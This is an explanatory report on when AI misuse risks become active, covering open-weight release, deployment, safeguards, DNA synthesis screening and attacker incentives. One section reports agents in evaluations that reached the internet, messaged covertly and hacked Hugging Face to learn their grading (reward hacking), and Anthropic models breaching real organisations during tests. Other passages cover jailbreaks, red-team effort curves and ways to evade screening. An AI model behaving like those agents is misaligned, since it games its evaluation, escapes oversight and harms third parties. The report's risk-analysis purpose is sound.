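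The multipliers are still useful for showing what each form of release would have to achieve. According to the table, vetting reduces exposure from low-skill attackers a thousandfold but from states only elevenfold. Anterola and colleagues assume that nearly every state-level attacker could pose as a legitimate customer, so almost all of that elevenfold reduction has to come from filters, usage limits and monitoring. Vetting also changes which attackers matter most, with the share of estimated harm from groups that attack large companies rising from about a quarter under public access to about half under vetted access.

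The multiplier of 2 for downloadable weights is harder to defend because it is the same for everyone. A state agency could probably retrain a large model and run it on its own hardware. A small gang may have neither the hardware nor the skill, and might get more out of an ordinary account. It would benefit from the weights mainly if someone else adapted the model and sold access to it.

A developer may also call its access "trusted" even if its controls keep out few attackers. Anterola and colleagues want independent evidence of how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often clever prompts get past the model's refusals, and how often criminals take over legitimate customers' accounts. If the extortion gang buys a stolen login, it can use the model even if the developer's policy bars it from having an account.

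### Why a developer cannot take back published weights

While a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can close the gang's account, add a filter or withdraw the model. None of this works on weights that other people have downloaded. Each copy is complete and runs without contact with the developer, so deleting the original has no effect on the copies.

A licence can forbid using a model for extortion, but the developer doesn't know who has copies and can't see what they do with them. Anterola and colleagues note that people can also remove the safety features from their copies or build the copies into automated tools.

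The fact that publishing a model's weights can't be undone matters more because tests before release can miss some of what the model can do. If someone later discovers a capability the tests missed, a developer that sells access can tighten the terms, but one that has published the weights can only warn people. Before publishing, a developer therefore has to consider what the model might do with tools that don't exist yet. It also makes sense to start with internal use and widen access gradually, because the developer can still restrict future use at any point before it publishes the weights.

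Theft has the same effect as publication, except that the thief may keep the weights to himself.

Companies can repair the flaws that a model is good at finding, so publishing its weights doesn't make the danger permanent. Withholding the weights only delays attackers' access to a capability, because open models catch up quickly. But once attackers have the weights, a defender has to rely on the other three conditions.

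### The view that risk follows deployment

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They see both the benefits and the risks of AI as arising mainly from deployment and not from development. (Kapoor also led the study of open models and marginal risk described earlier.)

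They restated the argument five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). A long causal chain separates an increase in capability from its effects on society, and people and institutions can intervene at many points along it. They conclude that policymakers should worry less about how fast capabilities improve and concentrate on how people use them.

Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start to use the products, and institutions then reorganise around them. Each of these four stages takes time. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe.

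Generative AI appears to have spread faster than the personal computer did. In the United States, 40 per cent of adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent for the personal computer within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison ignores how many hours people spend using AI and how much more a computer cost. They also distinguish availability from use. According to their guide, hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's more powerful "thinking" models nearly a year after OpenAI released them.

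They may well be right about the economy as a whole, but average adoption is a poor guide to misuse. The manufacturer can lose its files if just one gang adopts the model. The gang doesn't need a redesigned factory or a legal department's approval, and it can tolerate an unreliable tool. The caution that slows down makers of self-driving cars hardly applies to people who don't bear the consequences of their mistakes.

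Slow diffusion may even hurt the manufacturer, because the manufacturer is one of the institutions that adapt slowly. If the gang starts using AI this month and the manufacturer takes two years to get AI tools that find and repair its own weak points, the gang has an advantage for most of those two years.

The argument from slow diffusion is more convincing for harms that can happen only after many people adopt the system. If hospitals all came to rely on one model for calculating doses, a single flaw could injure patients across a country. But hospitals would first have to buy the model, connect it to their records and change their routines, which would give regulators time to notice and intervene.

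### Agents that reached real systems during tests

In 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' systems while their developers were testing them. The best-known case involves Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation graded them.

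The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that the incident involved more than 1,200 agents. They exchanged messages on a hidden board, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face's servers.

After an investigation, OpenAI attributed the attack to unauthorised communication, extreme persistence on difficult tasks, and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Olson objects to a popular account of the incident that described the agents as a civilisation with conspiracies and sacrifices. In her view, such language draws attention away from OpenAI, which had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. The deployment condition was met because the agents could reach Hugging Face, whether or not they had anything like feelings or loyalties.

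Kapoor and Narayanan report that OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and that agents attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious software. At the end of July, according to the news agency Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic used one of these models only internally.

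In Apollo's terms, the context was a test, and OpenAI's agents had an affordance without the matching permission. They had a working route to the internet but no authority to attack anyone through it. An inventory based on the test plan would have missed the danger, because it would have listed only the access OpenAI meant the agents to have. OpenAI would have needed to check what the agents could connect to.

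The incidents also expose a gap in the exposure multipliers. Anterola and colleagues put internal use at about 0 after considering misuse by employees, intrusion and theft. They were modelling attacks by people, so they left out what an agent might do unprompted. For that pathway a developer's own test machines may be more dangerous than a public chatbot, since developers often test a model with more tools and fewer safeguards than customers get. (AISI, for instance, switched off the models' safeguards for its Zero Energy test.)

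Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in some fields, such as cybersecurity, because progress is uneven across fields.

Kapoor and Narayanan stand by much of the rest. They see the incidents mainly as a failure of security, and they argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they disagree with security specialists who regard the problem as an old one with ready-made solutions, because they think that keeping agents under control as they improve will require new research, usable tools and changes in how AI companies operate. Many AI safety researchers see the incidents chiefly as a failure of *alignment*,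 the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good if companies spent it on control.

They also argue that the incidents support their view that dangers will emerge gradually. The public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and people reacted fiercely even though the damage was fairly small.

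This is some reason for optimism, but the evidence is biased because investigators can only count the agents they catch, and the agents that are worst at hiding are the easiest to catch. More skilled agents could have got out without being detected. A gradual increase in harm also doesn't help much unless companies respond to the early cases, and Olson's account suggests that OpenAI missed several months of warnings.

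### Access in practice

One could count the tests as deployment, since the agents were running with tools and a connection to the outside world. The original claim that risk follows deployment would then still hold, but it would be much less reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor expected deployment to be slow because customers and institutions take years to change. But a developer can give an agent internet access in an afternoon, or fail to notice that the agent already has it.

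A harm therefore depends on effective access, which means that an actor on the pathway can use the system, with or without the developer's consent, and that the system can reach whatever the harm requires. If the system acts unprompted, it needs no outside user, so only its reach matters.

Market release is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI risk to become active. The internal model at Anthropic had no customers, but it got into a real organisation. Conversely, if a company sold a model to thousands of customers as a help-desk assistant with no tools and working filters, a gang with an account still couldn't use it to attack a network.

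In the extortion example, the risk to the manufacturer stayed latent before the launch because the model ran in a closed laboratory. The developer has to keep checking that the laboratory is closed. It can review who has logged in and, before each run, try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. If the attempt succeeds, the model may already be able to reach the manufacturer's server, six months before the first customer opens an account.

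## Barriers: what still stands between access and harm

The criminal group in the extortion example now has an account with the developer and can direct the model at the manufacturer's network. The group may still fail if the model refuses to help, the developer notices and closes the account, or the manufacturer has already updated its server. Each of these is a barrier, which means any obstacle on the pathway other than the system's own lack of ability.

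A barrier can be useful without stopping everyone. A filter that delays an amateur for months may delay an intelligence service for only an afternoon, so it matters for the amateur's pathway to harm but hardly for the intelligence service's. The barrier condition is met for a given actor once the remaining obstacles can no longer stop that actor.

### Where barriers act

| Where the barrier acts | Examples | What erosion looks like | What to measure |
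|---|---|---|---|
| On the model | Refusals, monitoring, account bans | A prompt that defeats the refusals circulates, or banned customers return under new names | Hours that paid testers need to get forbidden help; share of staged misuse that monitoring catches |
| On materials and skills | Laboratories, reagents, practised hands | Suppliers stop checking customers, or robots take over the handiwork | Share of novices who complete a laboratory task; share of test orders that suppliers stop |
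| On the target | Software updates, backups, intrusion detection | Repairs fall behind the discovery of new flaws | Days from discovery to repair; time until defenders notice a practice attack |
| In society | Law, norms, habits of verification, emergency response | Staff still trust a familiar voice after software can imitate it | Share of staff who call back before paying; response times in drills |

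Ransomware needs no laboratory, so the manufacturer has to rely on the other barriers in the table. A biological attack involves more steps. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide it into seven, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of the seven easier, though they admit this judgement is subjective.

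Small gains at several steps can add up. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each of seven independent steps, he completes all of them 0.8 per cent of the time. Raising the chance to 75 per cent at four of the steps brings his overall chance to 4 per cent. But if he has no chance at one of the other three steps, his overall chance stays at zero.

ESM3 also illustrates a gap in a legal barrier. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. But the European Commission's guidelines mostly reserve the term "general-purpose" for models that generate human language, and ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 currently. One way to measure a legal barrier is to list the models that could contribute to a harm and count how many the law covers.

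Developers' own promises are another social barrier. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The best policy scored 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent, though companies' actual practice may be better or worse than their written policies. Stelling and colleagues want each company to set a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard of protection that it must meet when that sign appears. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Competition between developers is one possible reason.

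### Removed, bypassed or overtaken

People sometimes remove a barrier. A developer may switch off a filter that annoys paying customers, or a user may fine-tune an open model until it no longer refuses anything.

An attacker can also bypass a barrier that still works against everyone else, as when a gang uses a stolen login to get past the developer's identity checks. Attackers might one day bypass the need for practical skill in biology in a similar way. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. In six months, the cost of making a certain protein fell to $422 per gram, below the previous record of $698.

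People still chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients, so a novice could not have done this by typing a request. But if robotic laboratories accept work from the public, their customer checks will have to stop some of the people who are now stopped by their lack of skill.

Finally, a barrier can fail when attacks are faster or more numerous than its designers expected. Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer spots 99 per cent of fake invoices. With ten fakes a year, the company pays one about every ten years. If criminals use AI to send a thousand a year, it pays ten a year. Testing the clerk's accuracy would not reveal this increase, because only the number of attempts has changed. Similarly, monthly software updates are adequate if criminals need six weeks to exploit a newly published flaw, but if a model can do it in a day, the company may be exposed for most of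 a month.

### Why layers fail together

Defenders usually rely on several barriers. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in industry and medicine, compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese placed one behind another. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up. Some holes come from immediate mistakes, such as opening an infected attachment. Others come from decisions that managers or designers made long before, such as putting off an update, and may go unnoticed for years.

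Several imperfect barriers can give strong protection if they fail independently. Four barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a shared weakness disables all four on one attempt in a hundred, the total failure rate rises to about 1 in 100, and adding a fifth barrier with the same weakness would barely lower it.

Barriers can easily share a weakness. If a developer trains a model to refuse criminal requests and uses a second copy to monitor the answers, wording that misleads one copy may also mislead the other. If the manufacturer's backups and alarms depend on one administrator account, a thief who gets the password can disable both.

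Layers of defence are more likely to be independent if different organisations run them at different points on the pathway to harm. For example, a flaw in an AI company's filter should have little effect on a DNA supplier's customer checks. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND recommends four layers against AI-assisted biological weapons: restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response.

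Reason's Swiss cheese model was meant for accidents, in which nobody is looking for holes in the barriers, whereas an attacker looks for them and may use AI to do so. A barrier's average failure rate therefore understates the risk of an attack succeeding, because attackers concentrate their attempts on its weakest point.

### Measuring a safeguard by the effort it takes to defeat

Determined people can eventually get around most safeguards on a model, so it is more useful to ask how long this takes them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) bases its risk estimate on that time. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant, which would be dangerous without safeguards, adds no more than a stated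 amount of expected harm.

1. Experts write a set of requests that represent the help a novice would need to cause the harm.
2. A *red team*, which is a group that the developer pays to defeat its safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker, which it measures in a separate test.
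4. From these records it draws a curve, *E*(*r*), for the total time needed to get around the safeguards for *r* requests.
5. It combines the curve with estimates of how long novices would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed.

If a novice makes *Q* requests a week, *r* requests to an unguarded model take *r*/*Q* weeks. With safeguards, the novice needs *E*(*r*) weeks more to reach the same chance of success:

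*p*(guarded, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks) = *p*(unguarded, after *r*/*Q* weeks)

The expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success across people who give up at different points. The uplift is this expected harm minus the harm expected without the assistant.

Suppose 40 amateurs a year try to extort a manufacturer. With an unguarded model, ten weeks of work gives each a 10 per cent chance of success, and half of them persist that long, so an average of two attacks a year succeed. If safeguards add 15 weeks to the work needed for the same chance, and only one amateur in twenty will persist for 25 weeks, the average falls to 0.2 a year. If 0.1 attacks a year would have succeeded without AI, and each successful attack costs $1 million, the unguarded model adds $1.9 million of expected harm a year and the guarded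 model adds $100,000.

The extra 15 weeks disappear for everybody once someone publishes a *universal jailbreak*, a simple way of rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated this and found that risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices needed time to use the new help. They therefore assume that a developer who fixes the problem or restricts access within a month is fast enough.

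A month would have been too long for the manufacturer, because the gang broke in just three weeks after opening its account. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly for harms that take only a few days or a few requests. They also call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The method covers only AI models that run under the developer's control.

### A trial of novices in a laboratory

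Lack of practical skill may be the most commonly cited barrier to AI-assisted biological weapons. Scientists have *tacit knowledge* that is hard to learn from text, such as how to recognise by eye whether cells are healthy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help people who lack this knowledge.

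Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 with the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no protocols and no help from staff.

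The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

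Four of the 77 people with language models achieved this (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models helped people finish, but it can't rule out that they more than doubled the success rate.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

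Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with language models as without them, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that language models helped at all at 85.5 per cent. This is a reasonable best guess, but it is weaker evidence than the main outcome because they chose the analysis after seeing the results.

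The trial's main problem was that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even so, about 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the central tasks in eight weeks, with a laboratory and all the materials provided. An attacker would first have to obtain both, then join the separate tasks into one project, but could also spend more than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help. In 2025, practical work was still a substantial barrier for novices with this much time, even when they had a chatbot.

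Computer-based tests had suggested otherwise. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Novices using models also perform worse than the models do alone. On one virology test, novices with models scored 28 per cent, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

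The participants seem to have failed because of bad advice from the models as well as a lack of hands-on training. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, also found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. A better model would not give users hands-on training, but it could make fewer of these errors, and developers may already have reduced them.

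The trial therefore provides little evidence about models released in 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably thought that other barriers would stop many of the newly skilled people, or that most of the danger comes from people who need no such help.

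### Counting each change once

If next year's models recommend the right DNA sequences and more novices finish the work, one analyst may record a gain in capability and another may record the same change as the loss of an expertise barrier. If the better model doubles a novice's chance of success, an analyst who counts that doubling under both capability and barriers will report a fourfold increase.

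Barriers need to be a separate condition because some can change while the model stays the same, such as the manufacturer's updates or a supplier's customer checks. The separate condition is largely unnecessary when the barrier is a lack of knowledge that a model can supply. Clymer and colleagues treat model capability and barriers separately in their calculation. A more capable model raises the chance of success without safeguards, a better filter raises the time needed to evade it, and measures in society reduce either the damage from a successful attempt or the chance that people would succeed anyway.

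Recording each change only under the condition where it began avoids counting it twice. If the system does better on a task than it did before, with refusals switched off and the same tools in both tests, the change belongs to capability. A change in who can use the system or what it can access belongs to deployment. A change in any other obstacle belongs to barriers, and a change in what an actor would gain or lose belongs to incentives.

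| Change | Record it under |
|---|---|
| A new model gives novices correct laboratory advice | Capability |
| A developer opens a model to the public | Deployment |
| A robotic laboratory lets a model run its equipment | Deployment |
| A robotic laboratory stops checking its customers | Barriers |
| A prompt that defeats a model's refusals circulates | Barriers |
| A new model exploits flaws faster than monthly updates can fix them | Capability |
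| Insurers start to pay larger ransoms | Incentives |

The last model in the table doesn't change the updates, but it is fast enough that they no longer protect the company. An analyst still has to note this when deciding whether the risk is active. The rule that the faster model should count only once applies when explaining why the risk changed or estimating by how much.

### Restricted access as a barrier that decays

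By this rule, giving more people access to a model is a change in deployment. But restricting access works much like a barrier, and it becomes less effective over time even if the developer keeps every promise, because other developers build equally capable models and eventually one of them publishes the weights.

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner defines an *adaptation buffer* as the time between when a few leading developers have a new capability and when it is widely available. She argues that governments can't keep such capabilities scarce for good, so they should use this time to prepare.

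The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long the buffer lasts. On AISI's easier range, the open model Kimi K3 completed the attack about four months after Claude Mythos Preview first did. The Decoder also put open models' lag in cyber performance that summer at about four months. But Kimi K3 completed fewer steps on average, so the lag was longer for an attacker who needs reliable results.

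Defenders may have less time than the buffer suggests. If a developer takes two months to disclose a new capability, a four-month buffer leaves defenders two. A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to wait. Defenders' own speed matters just as much. A hospital that needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system will be exposed for five months after a four-month buffer ends. The developer could close that gap only by helping the hospital work faster or by persuading competing developers to wait.

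These figures are for cyberattacks. The lag for open models may be longer or shorter in biology, where the people who download them would also need time for practical work.

### Rebuilding a barrier: DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA online instead of extracting it from an organism. Suppliers can *screen* orders by checking the customer and comparing the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organisations began to look for ways to prevent misuse.

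Screening in the United States was voluntary for many years. The government issued a framework for it in 2024, but a presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, according to a notice on the *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page of ASPR, the federal health department's emergency preparedness office. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it came 15 months after the order's deadline and will not be fully in force until October 2027.

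Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, can run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

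The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening programs and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Until now, the government has mostly had to rely on suppliers' own accounts of their screening.

But the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers who serve only such customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, partly because a later president could revise the policy. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees a chance that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep selling to the American market.

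*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, quotes experts who welcome the policy but see further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, while many older machines remain in use.

AI may also weaken the screening itself. According to an opinion article in The Scientist, programs that look for resemblance to known threats become less reliable if AI can redesign a sequence while preserving its dangerous function. Attackers could then bypass screening even if every supplier took part. NTI therefore wants NIST to also test the programs against AI-designed sequences.

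Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 that would make the strength of this barrier measurable. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want screening to be cheap and easy for legitimate customers. All three work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped pay for the laboratory trial.

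If 80 per cent of suppliers screened orders and 90 per cent of those recognised a dangerous one, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time, but a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never fail. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep outsiders uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. That uncertainty would make it harder for honest customers and researchers to check whether the barrier works, so much would depend on the quality of NIST's tests.

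## Incentives: who would act, how often and why

The criminal group in the extortion example can reach the manufacturer's old server and has a model that can break in. The group still has to decide that the attack is worth the trouble.

The old server gave many criminal groups the *opportunity* to attack the company, and the prospect of a ransom gave them an *incentive*. Only one group formed the *intent* to do so, and the company's managers had no way of knowing which one.

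An outsider can often estimate an incentive with simple arithmetic. Suppose a criminal group is considering an attack on a company of a given size, with a 5 per cent chance of success and a typical ransom of $300,000. The attack costs $2,000 in tools and labour and carries a 1 per cent chance of arrest, which the group would regard as a loss of $500,000. The expected gain per attempt is $15,000 − $2,000 − $5,000, or $8,000. An analyst can estimate these figures from ransom payments, prices on criminal markets and arrest records without knowing anything about the particular group.

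To establish intent, the analyst would need an informant or the group's messages. Lone terrorists often reveal little, even over years of planning. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites two studies in which only 21 and 26 per cent of them told anyone specific details of their plans, although a third study found that 76 per cent revealed something. On average, 1,900 days passed between lone terrorists' first preparations and their arrest.

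Incentives other than money are harder to estimate. The Federation of American Scientists points out that states, criminals, terrorists and companies differ in what they want, how far ahead they plan and whom they answer to. States may also act through contractors or volunteer hackers so that they can deny involvement. When officials delegate decisions to an AI system, a rival may mistake the system's behaviour for the officials' intent.

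### How many actors, and how many attempts

The incentive condition is more useful when split into two quantities, the number of actors who would try (*N*) and the number of attempts each would make per year (*λ*). The expected number of attempts per year is *N* × *λ*, summed over all kinds of actor. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*Nλ*).

Suppose 200 groups use the model for extortion and each attacks 50 companies a year. That is 10,000 attacks a year. If the groups choose at random among 100,000 similar companies, the manufacturer has about a 10 per cent chance of being a target each year.

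Once many people can use a system, estimating how many would misuse it, and how often, is more informative than asking whether anyone would. If one person in 10,000 would misuse a model, a laboratory with forty employees has a 0.4 per cent chance of employing such a person, while a million customers would include about a hundred. Incentives can therefore keep a risk latent while few people have access, but after a public release they mostly determine how often someone tries.

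### Why many possible harms are rare

Almost any driver has the skill and equipment to run down pedestrians on purpose, but hardly any do. Few people want to, and some of those who want to are afraid of punishment. If the same is true of AI misuse, an estimate based only on what people could do with a model will greatly overstate what they will do.

This argument is most common for attacks meant to kill large numbers of people. Biologists have had powerful tools for decades and have seldom misused them. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 research institutes. Most participants thought misuse of biological material was very unlikely compared with other criminal or terrorist threats, and they could name only one large-scale case connected with research, the 2001 anthrax letters. Fear of getting caught is probably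 only part of the reason misuse is rare. An interview with the bioengineer Drew Endy in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* includes an inherited cultural prohibition among the obstacles to biological attack.

Few of those who want to kill on this scale would keep trying for long enough. Righetti draws on a survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median respondent gave science and engineering graduates a 0.8 per cent chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5 per cent after six months and 7 per cent after a year. After allowing for how many people would give up, Righetti finds that 85 per cent of the expected successes come from people who work at it for at least six months.

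States have the staff and patience, but other states can identify and punish them. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, state-centred arms control stigmatised biological weapons and reduced their military use.

One reply is that even if very few people would attempt such an attack, a large enough group of users will probably include some of them. If one person in ten million would attempt it, a tool that only a thousand specialists can use will almost certainly never reach such a person. If a hundred million people can use it, about ten would try, even though nobody has become more violent.

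Another reply is that past attacks may have been rare because they were difficult. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, and its attempts to attack people with botulism failed. A casualty count would not reflect this desire to kill. Righetti also cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists and other violent groups to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 130 involved biological agents, and 26 of those succeeded. The true number of attempts is probably higher, since failures are harder to observe than successes.

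The evidence supports a low rate of attempts, but attempts can also be rare because people don't try what they expect to fail at. Even a complete record of attempts would therefore not show how many people would try if AI made success more likely. Few drivers deliberately run people over, although doing so takes no skill, which suggests that the desire to kill strangers is scarce. But somebody who wants to start an epidemic may have no interest in running people over.

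Deterrence of states also depends on circumstances. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War. It adds that mutual deterrence could give states a reason to develop catastrophic biological weapons if politics became less stable or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, broke down. If a state can act through proxies, its rivals may not know whom to punish.

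### An estimate of rare attempts

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, used these considerations to model attacks in which one to five people engineer a virus and cause an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. He compared the present with a future in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. His central estimates assume that nobody adds new protections.

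| Group | People | Able to make a virus in a laboratory: now | With AI | Would try in a year, per million able to succeed: now | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

After allowing for practical obstacles such as police detection, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out the attack now and 981,000 could with the AI system. He gives each attack a 20 per cent chance of growing into an epidemic. In his estimate, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, which implies roughly one attack every 130 years now and one every 19 years with the AI system.

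The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. He also assumes that AI would double the rate of attempts in those groups. If the rate stayed the same, the estimated risk with AI would be about 40% lower.

Righetti admits that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. His 90 per cent range for the risk with AI is 0.15 to 13 per cent a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his model, and their median estimates were a little lower, at 0.1 per cent now and 0.6 per cent with AI. Their agreement is only moderately reassuring, since they were reviewing his model and had little more data on attempts than he did.

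### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

A small group of powerful actors may be more dangerous than a large group of weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compared the two with a simple model of biological attacks. It rests on these assumptions:

1. An attack consists of several independent steps, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them.
2. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for actors with little power (skill and resources), rises steeply once they have about as much as the step requires, and levels off near certainty.
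3. Power follows a *power law*, so whenever power increases by a fixed factor, the number of actors with that much power falls by a fixed factor.

If *x* is an actor's power, *s*(*x*) the chance of success at each step and *n* the number of steps, the expected successes from actors of that power are proportional to

*x*^(−*a*) × *s*(*x*)^*n*

where *a* determines how quickly powerful actors become scarce. The first part favours weak actors, because there are so many of them, while the second favours strong ones, and more so as the number of steps increases.

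Suppose there are a million hobbyists with a 10 per cent chance of success at each step, 10,000 trained scientists with a 40 per cent chance, and 100 state-level teams with a 95 per cent chance. If everyone tries once, the expected numbers of successful attacks are:

| Steps | Hobbyists | Trained scientists | State-level teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 16 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 256 | 81 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 90 |

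These invented figures reproduce the pattern that Sandberg and Nelson found. When an attack takes many steps, the most likely attacker is a powerful one, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the most likely attackers. Qureshi and colleagues apply this result to the protein-design model ESM3, arguing that a tool that makes several steps easier in effect reduces the number of steps.

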